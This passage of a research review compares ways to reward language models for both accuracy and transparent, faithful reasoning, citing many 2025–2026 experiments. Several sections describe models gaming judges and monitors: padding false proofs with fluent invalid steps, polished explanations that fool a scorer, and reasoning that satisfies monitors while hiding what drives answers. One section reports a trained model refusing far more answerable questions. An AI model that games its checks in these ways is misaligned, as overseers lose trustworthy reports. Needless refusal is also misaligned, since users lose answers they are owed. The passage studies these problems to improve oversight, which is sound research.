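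Training with the verifier reversed the decline. Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, until the solutions were as legible as the starting model's. The helpful prover became more accurate than the starting model, but gained only about half as much as the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and that of the model trained on correctness alone at 80%.

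The tax may be smaller than these figures suggest. The prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text, which Kim and Lee's decoupled game avoids by using a separate translator. Kirchner and colleagues also compared the helpful prover with a fully trained model. Stopping that model's training earlier would have left it less accurate but more legible, although they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

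The prover-verifier game also needs a verifier of suitable size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, training was unstable and produced weak, illegible provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the provers were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause in either case.

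### A fixed judge and a hard gate

Tu, Li and Wen (2026) got the opposite result in *H2R*, where the gate performed best. They built a set of 151 competition-style problems, each with three linked questions, the last of which usually requires a proof. The model received solutions to the first two questions as hints during training, but had no hints during testing.

OpenAI's o3-mini compared each proof with a human solution, marked it correct or incorrect, and gave the reasoning a process score p from 1 to 5. The reward for a correct answer was

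0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

and a wrong answer earned 0. A correct answer therefore earned between 0.7 and 1. Tu and colleagues compared this hard gate with a soft gate, which let wrong answers earn something, and with a plain weighted sum. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each.

| Rule | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% |
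| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The process score measures what Tu and colleagues call structural fluency, not whether each step is valid. The last question usually states the claim to be proved, so a model can copy the claim, put plausible but invalid steps before it, and still look rigorous. The judge's instructions capped the score of a wrong answer at 3, and about a third of the wrong answers in the ungated run received that maximum.

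Group standardisation probably made this worse. Tu and colleagues sampled only two responses per problem. If the ungated version used the same weights, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7, so a correct response always scored higher than a wrong one in the same pair. But if both responses were wrong, the more fluent one got an advantage of +1 and the other got −1. At 40% accuracy, both responses are wrong in at least 36% of pairs.

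But the accuracy results are weak evidence. The test had 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead is two problems over the soft gate and three over the sum. Changing the 0.6 and the 4 in the formula mattered about as much. With other values, the hard gate's accuracy ranged from 39.37% to 42.75%, which is no clear improvement on the other rules. The exact 0% is also surprising, since the judge could still give a wrong answer a 3. It may only mean that no wrong answer earned any reward for its score.

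The two results can both be true. Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier on wrong solutions written to fool it, and the gate seems to have failed because it made those solutions too easy to recognise. Tu and colleagues used a fixed judge, so their gate could not harm the judge's training, and it removed the reward for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues also judged the gate by how robust the verifier became, whereas Tu and colleagues judged it by how many problems the model solved.

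Other methods with fixed scores also use gates. *StructReward* (2026), a method for multimodal reasoning, gives a model credit for steps that match a reference solution only if its final answer is correct. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for format. The gate is fairly strict, because a well-formatted correct answer earns about 1.21 if all its steps match the reference but only 0.35 if none do.

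### Judging the steps separately from the answer

A wrong solution may contain nine good steps and one bad one, so a designer might prefer to score each step, but this is difficult to do well. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trials of many step-level rewards, including scores from judge models, checks on intermediate values, and separate rewards for the reasoning and answer tokens. None gave a useful learning signal on any of three model sizes, and the designs that looked plausible suited only one kind of task.

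*FaithRL* makes the problem easier by using questions whose necessary evidence is known. The model answers them by combining facts from several documents. For some questions a necessary document is missing, and the right response is "I don't know". The method combines a reward for the outcome with a filter on the steps.

The outcome reward depends on x₀, the share of questions the model answered correctly before training, and y₀, the share it answered incorrectly.

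| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, or refusal of an unanswerable question | y₀ |
| Refusal of an answerable question | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −x₀ |

If the question is answerable and the model answers it correctly with probability p, its expected reward for answering is py₀ − (1 − p)x₀. This is positive only if p exceeds x₀/(x₀ + y₀). The next table applies this calculation to two models, based on their results on MuSiQue, the question set used in training.

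| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training, x₀ | 0.541 | 0.592 |
| Wrong before training, y₀ | 0.328 | 0.163 |
| Chance of success above which answering pays | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Expected reward for answering with a 70% chance | +0.067 | −0.064 |

Under FaithRL's reward, when the chance of being right is 70%, Llama gets a higher expected reward by answering and Qwen by refusing. A reward of 1 for a right response and 0 for anything else would favour answering an answerable question at any chance above zero. TruthRL, an earlier method, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so it favours answering above 50% for every model. *FaithRL* presents its reward as a way to push weak models towards accuracy and strong ones towards caution. But its threshold depends only on the model's past record, and a designer might prefer one that reflects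 how much harm a wrong answer does.

Under GRPO, the exact reward amounts matter only when a group contains all three outcomes. If the group contains only right and wrong answers, standardisation produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

The filter then decides which steps the advantage affects. A second model checks whether the required evidence supports each step. Training reinforces only the supported steps in a correct answer and discourages only the unsupported steps in a wrong one. If three of the four steps in a wrong answer are supported, training makes the fourth less likely and neither reinforces nor discourages the other three. Ordinary GRPO would penalize those three as well, while adding the task and transparency rewards would give them credit.

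The results below are averages over three sets of questions. "Right" includes proper refusals.

| Method | Llama, right | Llama, wrong | Qwen, right | Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO on correctness alone | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

FaithRL gave the fewest wrong answers on both models without lowering the overall share of right responses by more than half a point. Qwen achieved this only with both parts of the method. It was right 79.8% of the time with the outcome reward alone and 77.8% with the filter alone. The share of its steps supported by the evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while GRPO and TruthRL produced no meaningful improvement.

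After FaithRL, Qwen correctly answered 54.2% of the answerable MuSiQue questions, compared with 65.9% after GRPO, a loss of helpfulness that the averages don't show. It gave fewer wrong answers, 9.1% instead of 23.5%, but refused about 37% of these questions instead of 11%.

The reasoning in wrong answers also showed little sign of improving. On two sets of mathematics problems that the model had not trained on, its correct answers had a larger share of supported steps after FaithRL than after GRPO. In its wrong answers, the share was 41.0% after both methods on one set, but on the other it was 42.6% after FaithRL and 55.4% after GRPO. This comparison is rough, because the FaithRL model gave fewer than half as many wrong answers on the second set, and those were probably on harder problems. Still, FaithRL never rewards good steps in wrong answers, so there is little reason to expect more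 of them.

Feng and colleagues tested another way to protect candour without rewarding it. They penalised the model for drifting from its starting point only when a response failed but was in the correct format. Across 20 matched pairs of runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty made the rate of admitted failures much more consistent, but the model solved fewer problems. A 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more problems with the penalty. The penalty can only preserve behaviour the starting model already has, so it would not teach candour to a model that hides its failures. Confession training, by contrast, does reward honesty after a failure.

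## What transparency costs in accuracy under each form

Kirchner and colleagues' model lost accuracy when it was trained to be checkable, a loss called the legibility tax. This loss may be unavoidable, because some problems may be easier to solve with reasoning that nobody can follow. Or it may come from the rule that combined the rewards, in which case a better rule would avoid it.

In theory, a transparency requirement can lower the highest achievable accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, because it only rules policies out. However, training rarely finds the most accurate policy, and an extra reward can lead it to a more accurate policy than the task reward alone would. So if rewarding transparency raises accuracy in an experiment, training on the task reward alone had not reached the highest accuracy the model could achieve. A fair test of the rules for combining rewards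 would change only the rule and keep the task, model and transparency reward the same.

### One task under several rules

Kancheti and colleagues came closest to such a test. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about images, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. Half of the task reward was for choosing the right option and half was for following the required format. The researchers also scored the models' reasoning in three ways and set a minimum average for each score.

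| Score | What earns it | Minimum | Responses that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A judge that sees only the text finds that the reasoning leads to the answer | 0.95 | Correct answers |
| Semantic grounding | The share of statements about the image that a judge with access to the image finds accurate | 0.95 | Correct answers |
| Spatial grounding | Overlap between the boxes the model draws around objects and the annotated boxes | 0.7 (0.65 in the appendix) | All answers to questions with annotated boxes |

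The consistency minimum applies to the share of correct answers whose reasoning supports them. If wrong answers were included and counted as zero, average consistency could never exceed accuracy, which was about 65% on the test questions, and the minimum would be unreachable.

Kancheti and colleagues compared this constrained method with two simpler rules, which they call additive and multiplicative. If C is correctness, T consistency, F format and G spatial grounding, the rewards are

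additive: (C + CT + FG) / 3

multiplicative: (CT + FG) / 2

The additive rule rewards consistency only when the answer is right. Apart from the grounding term, it is therefore a correctness gate with a bonus of 1 rather than a plain sum, and the multiplicative rule is the product. The next table compares the two rules on a question whose right answer is "box", leaving out grounding and the constant factors.

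| Reasoning leads to | Answer given | Plain sum, C + T | Additive rule, C + CT | Multiplicative rule, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Box | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lamp | Box | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | Lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Box | Lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a plain sum, a model that reasons its way to "lamp" earns the same reward whether it answers "lamp" or "box". Kancheti and colleagues did not test a plain sum. Their successful method is a constraint that includes a correctness gate, and the two methods they compared it with also had a gate.

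The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven sets of test questions.

| Training rule | Correct | Reasoning inconsistent with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 65.17% | 26.12% |
| Additive rule | 64.97% | 4.22% |
| Multiplicative rule | 63.47% | 19.61% |
| Constraint on consistency only | 66.16% | 0.54% |
| All three scores, fixed multipliers | 66.32% | 1.11% |
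| All three scores, adaptive multipliers | 67.16% | 1.73% |

The paper's abstract gives a starting inconsistency rate of 24.5% without naming the baseline. The text, tables and conclusion all give 26.1%, which is the rate after training on the task reward alone. The rate before that training was 7.4%, so the constraints mostly prevented inconsistency that task training would have caused.

The additive rule removed most of the inconsistency without measurably reducing accuracy. Kancheti and colleagues conclude that it sacrifices accuracy, but average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, and each average has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points from the size of the seven test sets alone.

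The multiplicative rule did lower accuracy, and it reduced inconsistency much less. The smaller reduction is puzzling because the rule gives a correct answer with inconsistent reasoning no more credit than a wrong answer, which should strongly discourage inconsistency. Kancheti and colleagues report one result per rule, so a second run might give a different figure.

More than half of the accuracy gain from the full method came from MindCube, a test that requires combining several views of a scene. After training on the task reward alone, the model's reasoning was inconsistent with its answer on 57.1% of MindCube questions. The constraints raised MindCube accuracy from 41.7% to 49.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the other tests.

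The original model scored 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned first. Task training may therefore have taught it to ignore its written reasoning, and the constraints may have helped by making that reasoning useful. If so, the result may not hold for tasks where the model already depends on reasoning that is hard to follow.

### How much the constraints contributed

With fixed multipliers, the method is a weighted sum of separately standardised scores rather than a constraint. This version gained 1.2 points of accuracy over the task reward alone and cut inconsistency to 1.1%. Dual ascent added another 0.8 points of accuracy but let inconsistency rise to 1.7%, as expected once the model exceeds the minimum. The additional 0.8 points are no larger than the standard error.

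Kancheti and colleagues credit most of the improvement to separate standardisation. They argue that if every response in a group has the same consistency score, that score cancels when the algorithm standardises the total. But it also cancels when the algorithm standardises it alone, because subtracting the mean leaves zero. Separate standardisation can still help by stopping the score with the larger spread from dominating, but their runs do not isolate this effect, because the run with fixed multipliers differs from the additive run in both the order of standardisation and the use of semantic grounding.

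Semantic grounding could raise accuracy by itself, because it rewards true statements about the picture, and describing the picture correctly is part of solving the problem. With all three constraints, the share of accurate statements rose from 72.7% to 86.0%.

### Separate losses in one model

Sivakumaran and colleagues found a clearer conflict between transparency and accuracy. In their method, REMUL, a speaker model writes reasoning and an answer. The training program cuts the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each part to three listener models, each of which continues it to its own answer. The speaker earns one point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, whether or not that answer is correct.

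They trained two speakers of about 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four other sets. One version received only the matching reward, another only a correctness reward, and a third the sum of the two. The full method used reinforcement learning for matching, then trained an adapter to predict the right answer, with the loss applied only to the answer tokens. They then merged the adapter into the speaker.

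Two further comparisons used other approaches. One rewarded the model directly for admitting that a hint had influenced it. The other used no reinforcement learning and steered the model by changing its internal activations as it wrote.

Besides hint admission, the table includes two tests of whether the model relies on its reasoning. The truncation test forces an answer after each fifth of the reasoning, and the score is higher when the model needs more of the text to answer correctly. The mistake test inserts an error at those points, and the score is higher when the error harms the final answer more. All figures are averages over the four question sets.

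| Method | Correct, Qwen3 | Hints admitted, Qwen3 | Truncation, Qwen3 | Mistakes, Qwen3 | Correct, Phi-4 | Hints admitted, Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Steering | 51.9% | 67.2% | 0.457 | 0.713 | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Matching only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 | 54.6% | 55.3% |
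| Sum | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Separate losses (REMUL) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Hint admission only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 | 47.4% | 65.6% |

Training on the correctness reward or the matching reward alone improved that reward's own goal, accuracy or candor about hints, and harmed the other. Training on the sum of the two left both models less accurate and less candid about hints than before. During that training, the matching reward rose slowly while correctness stagnated. When each reward had a separate loss, the Qwen3 speaker kept roughly 60% of the gain in hint admission from matching alone and 65% of the accuracy gain from correctness alone.

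Separate losses improved both accuracy and transparency over the original model, but accuracy was still 1.0 point lower on Qwen3 and about 1.5 points lower on Phi-4 than with training on correctness alone.

The sum may have failed more because of its weights than because it added the rewards. Its formula gives 3 points for a correct answer and up to 9 for matching, although Sivakumaran and colleagues call it balanced. They tried only this weighting, and standardised the total instead of each reward. REMUL's success doesn't establish that separating the rewards solved the problem, because the correctness training also changed from reinforcement learning to imitation of known answers. A run that rewarded matching first and correctness second, both by reinforcement learning, would help distinguish these explanations.

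The answer loss trains only the answer tokens, so it could teach the model to write the right answer even when its reasoning leads to a wrong one. Kancheti and colleagues tried to remove this mismatch. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not test for it directly, although REMUL's truncation and mistake scores were slightly lower than those from matching alone.

The gain in hint admission is based on few cases because it counts only those in which the hint changed the answer. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, one of the four sets, the rate rose from 56.7% (34 of 60 cases) before training to 59.3% (35 of 59) after it. Only the set of logic puzzles had more than a thousand cases, and its rate rose from 67.3% to 70.1%. The test also searches only for phrases such as "you said" or "hint", so it can count a passing mention as an admission. After training, the model changed its answer to match the hint on 41.8%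 of questions, up from 38.6%.

Training Qwen3 directly on hint admission raised its hint-admission score by 12.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points, a larger drop than under any other reward. Its truncation and mistake scores also fell, so by those two tests it relied less on its reasoning.

### Sums that cost little or nothing

A plain sum has also succeeded. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) built a collection of reasoning texts with each step labelled for whether the source documents support it. They used part of it to train a reward model, then trained three Qwen3 models on questions supplied with the text needed to answer them. The task reward was the word overlap with the right answer. They added, with equal weight, the share of steps that the reward model classified as supported. A wrong answer could still earn the second reward, and the algorithm standardised only the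 total.

The first two score columns below show overlap with the right answer, one for questions that require deduction and the other for questions that require linking facts. The last two show the share of steps that each of two judge models rated as supported.

| Model and reward | Deduction | Linking facts | Supported, Qwen judge | Supported, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
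| 1.7B, task only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B, sum | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B, before training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B, task only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B, sum | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B, before training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, task only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B, sum | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Training on the sum beat training on the task reward alone on every measure at every model size. On the 4-billion-parameter model, answer quality was similar in both runs for about 400 steps, then levelled off in the task-only run while it kept improving in the other. This fits the idea that the second reward helps training find better policies, because it still distinguishes between responses whose answers are equally good.

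The accuracy gains are stronger evidence than the judged score. The Qwen judge and a Gemma model of the same generation helped label the reward model's training data, so the reward and the test may share mistakes. The score also measures only support from the documents, which Pham and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness to the model's own process.

A driving model provides a less favourable case. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes a camera image, describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and plots a path for the next six seconds. Their stated goal is to minimise the distance from an expert driver's path, under the constraint that five links in this chain stay consistent. For example, the path must carry out the manoeuvre the model named. But they fixed the multipliers and left dual ascent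 for later work, so in practice they trained on an equally weighted sum of path accuracy, consistency and format.

A separate critic model estimated the probability that each of the five links was consistent. The consistency reward was the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so a single very poor link outweighs several good ones, as with the log-transformed rewards used to combine helpfulness and harmlessness.

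The comparison included three other ways to reward reasoning. The first used a judge that compared the model's output with an expert example. The second rewarded reasoning that made the model's own path more probable, and the third rewarded paths that were more probable after the model's own reasoning than after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. The table gives the average distance from the expert's path in metres and the share of responses judged consistent overall. The training data came from the United States.

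| Reward | Error, Germany | Consistent, Germany | Error, US | Consistent, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.117 | 27.7% | 5.475 | 31.8% |
| Path accuracy alone | 4.169 | 43.4% | 3.745 | 47.4% |
| Judge with expert example | 4.282 | 57.5% | 3.800 | 62.4% |
| Reasoning that predicts the model's path | 5.546 | 25.0% | 5.316 | 24.7% |
| Comparison with swapped reasoning | 4.196 | 43.9% | 3.734 | 48.9% |
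| Sum with the critic | 4.324 | 61.4% | 3.858 | 64.8% |

Training on path accuracy alone made the reasoning more consistent, the opposite of what happened on the image questions. Adding the critic's reward raised consistency by another 17 to 18 points but increased the error by 3.7% in Germany and 3.0% in the United States. Foutter and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about 5%. The error varied by only about 0.01 metres over three trials, so chance in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the increase. However, those trials do not measure how much the error would vary between training runs.

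Foutter and colleagues suggest that consistent reasoning helps in rare situations that ordinary driving data hardly covers. They added hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists to 66 images and used a judge model to assess whether the reasoning and the path were both appropriate responses. The model trained with the critic succeeded in five scenes (7.6%), against three (4.5%) for the model trained on path accuracy alone. This difference is too small to establish that the training helps.

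### Why the costs differ

The table compares each rule with training on the task reward alone. The REMUL rows show results for Qwen3, the *GRACE* row for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the driving row for Germany. Chen and colleagues' medical agent received its task reward only if citations supported all its claims.

| Experiment and rule | Can a wrong answer earn transparency credit? | Separate standardisation? | Change in transparency | Change in performance |
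|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kancheti and colleagues, additive rule | Not for consistency | No | Inconsistency down 21.9 points | Down 0.2 points |
| Kancheti and colleagues, multiplicative rule | Not for consistency | No | Inconsistency down 6.5 points | Down 1.7 points |
| Kancheti and colleagues, constraints | Only for spatial grounding | Yes | Inconsistency down 24.4 points | Up 2.0 points |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues, sum | Yes | No | Hint admission up 0.1 points | Down 4.2 points |
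| Sivakumaran and colleagues, separate losses | Yes | Separate stages | Hint admission up 4.8 points | Down 1.0 point |
| Pham and colleagues, sum | Yes | No | Supported steps up 2.3 to 3.0 points | Up 0.4 and 3.3 points |
| Foutter and colleagues, sum | Yes | No | Consistency up 18.0 points | Error up 3.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, transparency gate | Yes | No | Unsupported claims down 27.1 points | Up about 0.5 points |

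These results rule out the strongest version of the inherent-cost view, that more transparency always means less accuracy than training on the task alone. They do not show that the cost can always be avoided, because the successes and failures differ in more than the rule used to combine the rewards.

Restricting transparency credit to correct answers was neither necessary nor sufficient for improving both accuracy and transparency. Pham and colleagues improved both without it, while the multiplicative rule lost accuracy despite the restriction. Kancheti and colleagues gave credit for consistency only to correct answers in every run, so their results cannot show how much the restriction helped. Still, wrong answers were mostly consistent after training with all three constraints: 1.7% of all responses were inconsistent and 33% were wrong, so at most about 5% of the wrong answers can have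 been inconsistent. The model evidently learned to be consistent on correct answers and carried this over to wrong ones.

Separate standardisation was not necessary either, since the sum in *GRACE* worked without it. It may still have helped Kancheti and colleagues, whose three scores had very different scales.

There is better evidence that the quality of the transparency reward matters, because two of the experiments varied it. When Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced the three listeners with one chosen at random, accuracy on BIG-Bench Extra Hard fell from 33.3% to 29.2%, below its level before training, and hint admission fell from 59.3% to 56.1%. Using three copies of the same listener preserved accuracy but lost part of the gain in hint admission. In the driving experiment, the critic was least reliable at checking the scene description and its support for the justification. On those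 two links, the model trained with the critic was less consistent than the one trained with the expert example.

What the reward measures may matter even more. In *GRACE*, a supported step often brings the model closer to the answer. When the answer is correct, rewarding consistency with it favours reasoning that reaches the right conclusion, though that reasoning need not be true. The matching reward in REMUL has no such link to correctness, because listeners can agree with a wrong answer. Used alone, it lowered accuracy on both models. Nobody has tested this explanation by using both kinds of reward on the same task under the same rule.

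The trade-off between accuracy and transparency also depends on the model's starting abilities and its training data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary rewards cannot produce both robustness and faithfulness unless the model can already tell valid hints from misleading ones. Sivakumaran and colleagues also tried replacing their usual training mixture with FOLIO, one of their test sets. Accuracy on FOLIO rose from 77.3% to 83.0%, while hint admission was 61.3%, compared with 64.6% after the usual training and 63.0% before any training.

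These experiments provide little evidence about large models, because the trained models of known size had between 1.7 billion and about 14 billion parameters. Within that range, size had no clear effect. In *GRACE*, summing the rewards raised the share of supported steps most on the smallest model and least on the middle one. Kancheti and colleagues found a larger accuracy gain at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

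Many of the differences are also small enough to come from chance in training. Chen and colleagues found a half-point gain with the transparency gate, averaged over three runs, but the uncertainty in each figure is nearly as large (0.45 points with the gate and 0.38 with the task reward alone). This is good evidence against a large loss of accuracy, but not evidence of a gain. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards did. Kancheti, Sivakumaran and Pham and their colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs in their main comparisons, so differences of a point or less between their rules should carry little weight.

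## Does a higher transparency score mean more honest reasoning?

All of these experiments measured transparency with a score, such as the share of steps that a judge rates as supported. Training acts only on the score, so each form depends on how well the score tracks real transparency. In the running example, a fourth policy, the polished solver, writes tidy explanations that the scorer always accepts, but only 10% of its responses are really transparent.

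If polishing the explanations doesn't reduce accuracy, so that this policy is still correct 80% of the time, every way of combining the rewards selects it, because no other policy beats it on either score. A sum favours a higher proxy score at any positive weight. A correctness gate gives the full bonus to every correct answer, even when the explanation explains nothing. Under a constraint, the policy meets any floor on the proxy without being more transparent. The multiplier then falls towards zero, which a designer could mistake for a sign that transparency doesn't reduce accuracy.

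The forms differ when polish costs accuracy. Suppose the polished solver is correct only 50% of the time.

| Form | When it selects the polished solver |
|---|---|
| Sum | When w is above 2 |
| Correctness gate or product | Never |
| Transparency gate | When λ is below about 0.77 |
| Floor on transparency | When the floor is above 0.9, as part of a mixture |
| Strict priority for transparency | Always |

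A strict priority on transparency gives the proxy the most influence, because any gain in the score outweighs any loss of accuracy. Here it favors a policy that is 20 points less accurate than the clear solver because measured transparency rises from 0.9 to 1.0, even though real transparency falls from 0.9 to 0.1. With a slack of 0.1 in the score, the clear solver would be chosen instead. The correctness gate and the product favor the clear solver only because the other policy is less accurate, so they offer no protection when polishing the reasoning barely reduces accuracy. Leaving the reasoning unrewarded avoids optimizing for the proxy, but the designer still needs a sound measure for monitoring.

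### A bonus for depending on the reasoning

The experiments in *Why2Speak* used a reward that seems hard to satisfy with polish, because it tests behaviour instead of reading the text. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. Silence is right about 87% of the time. The reward is

R = C(1 + 0.3d)

where C is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The value of d is 1 if the model decides differently when the training program cuts its reasoning off partway, and 0 otherwise. This is a correctness gate with a bonus for decisions that seem to depend on the reasoning.

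Before training, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The filler contains no argument, so many of these changes must come from disrupting the usual format. Without any reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and nearly all the changed decisions went from silence to speech. A model that speaks whenever its reasoning is interrupted can therefore earn the bonus on most correct silences, whatever the reasoning contains.

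A fairer measure is the rate at which the real first half of the reasoning preserves the decision, minus the rate at which filler does. This gap was 0.126 before training.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correctness with the faithfulness bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

All six runs ended below the starting value. The bonus runs had a higher average (0.084 against 0.029), but the three runs rewarded for correctness alone differed by up to 0.18. Comparing only the second run of each would have shown a large benefit from the bonus, while comparing only the third would have shown harm.

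The proxy may not fully explain the poor result. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the responses earned the same reward, so even a better bonus might have had little effect. More varied sampling cut that share to about 3 in 16. The decisions did not improve, but that does not show whether the model relied more on its stated reasoning.

Another score, the share of cases in which the model's stated reason for speaking matched the labelled reason, did rise, from 37.8% before training to 42.5% after training on correctness and 47.4% with the bonus. This doesn't show that the model became more honest, because a stated reason can match the label without having influenced the decision. The labels are also uncertain, since two people who sorted 120 of the explanations using the same categories agreed on only 38.3% of them.

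### Reasoning that agrees with a wrong answer

In the image experiments of Zhao and colleagues, an all-or-nothing reward for correct answers with consistent reasoning led the model to follow hints. Unreliable judging probably doesn't explain this, since three judge models gave the same verdict on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the test set. But the score measured only whether the reasoning supported the answer, which Zhao and colleagues state is weaker than showing what produced it.

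In one example, the caption mislabels the item between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates as celery sticks. A model trained with hints but without the consistency requirement described the picture for itself and correctly answered "carrot sticks". With the requirement, the model only copied the caption's claim as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". This answer is wrong even though it agrees perfectly with the reasoning.

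Copying the hint could earn reward during training because half of the hints were correct. The consistency requirement also makes it harder to earn reward by ignoring a misleading hint. In tests of other models, many correct answers given after a misleading opening line failed the consistency check because the written reasoning still supported the wrong option.

### Measures that come apart

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether general-purpose reward models already recognise useful reasoning. To measure usefulness, which they called transfer utility, the researchers gave a weak model the opening of a stronger model's reasoning, let it continue, and recorded whether it reached the right answer. They repeated this with longer and longer openings and averaged the results. The data covered about 84,000 pieces of reasoning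 from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic questions.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but came eleventh on transfer utility. Across models and question sets, accuracy and transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking did well on both, ranking first on transfer utility and among the top four on accuracy.

Roytburg and colleagues scored reasoning from problems that all 12 models had solved, using two reward models that rate whole responses and one that rates steps. For individual pieces of reasoning, the scores had almost no rank correlation (about −0.09 to +0.02) with transfer utility, which measures how useful the reasoning is to a weaker model. Adding such a score to the task reward would therefore do almost nothing to train a model to write reasoning that a weaker model can use.

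Transfer utility is also an incomplete measure of transparency. In mathematics, a weak monitor was more often right when it flagged errors in the reasoning of models with higher transfer utility, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on planted errors. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared after the researchers accounted for length. A small model may be able to check arithmetic but lack the facts to check a claim in chemistry.

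Another problem with scoring individual steps is that a step that looks important may have had no effect on the final answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by generating 50 continuations from each point in a piece of reasoning and calculating how often the model reached its original answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice suggested that it might have made an error. The first suggestion did not change the probability of reaching its original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

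Only 1.8% of steps in the main test reliably changed the probability by more than 10 points. Judge models had trouble identifying these steps from the text. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the noise ceiling, which is the score that repeating the measurement would achieve. After training for the task, judges reached about half the ceiling on wrong answers but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones. Training on such judgements could therefore reward steps that merely look decisive. Du and colleagues also note that their measure can't detect a logically necessary step if the model would have reached the same answer from any point.

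A model can admit to using a hint even if its stated reasoning doesn't determine its answer. Du and colleagues asked a small model to judge moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting a verdict. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that changed the likely verdict. With the cue, only 15% did, so in most of these responses, any step that mentioned the cue did not change the likely verdict either. This fits the result for REMUL's comparison model, which admitted to using hints more often after being trained directly to do so, but relied less on its reasoning.

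Researchers have also trained three models for one of two kinds of faithfulness, then measured both kinds. Tests of the first kind change the prompt or the written reasoning and measure the effect on the answer. Tests of the second kind alter information stored in the model's parameters. Training for the second kind consistently improved both, while training for the first gave less reliable gains. Improvement on one test of the first kind often did not carry over to the others, so a designer who rewards the result of a single test, such as truncation, can't assume that other aspects of faithfulness will also improve.

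### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Rewarding reasoning for satisfying a monitor has in some experiments made the monitor less accurate. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose a reward that needs no judge and no labels. It pays for reasoning that predicts the model's own output better than the other reasoning in the group does. If response i has reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, and x is the prompt, the score is

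Iᵢ = log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log(average of π(oᵢ | zₖ, x) over the group)

π is the probability that the model assigns to the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.3 on average across all 16 pieces of reasoning in the group. The score is then log 3, or about 1.1. If every piece of reasoning makes the output equally likely, the score is zero. The algorithm divides the score by the output's length, rescales it, caps it and adds it to the other rewards. The cap limits how much a model can gain by trading correctness for a higher score.

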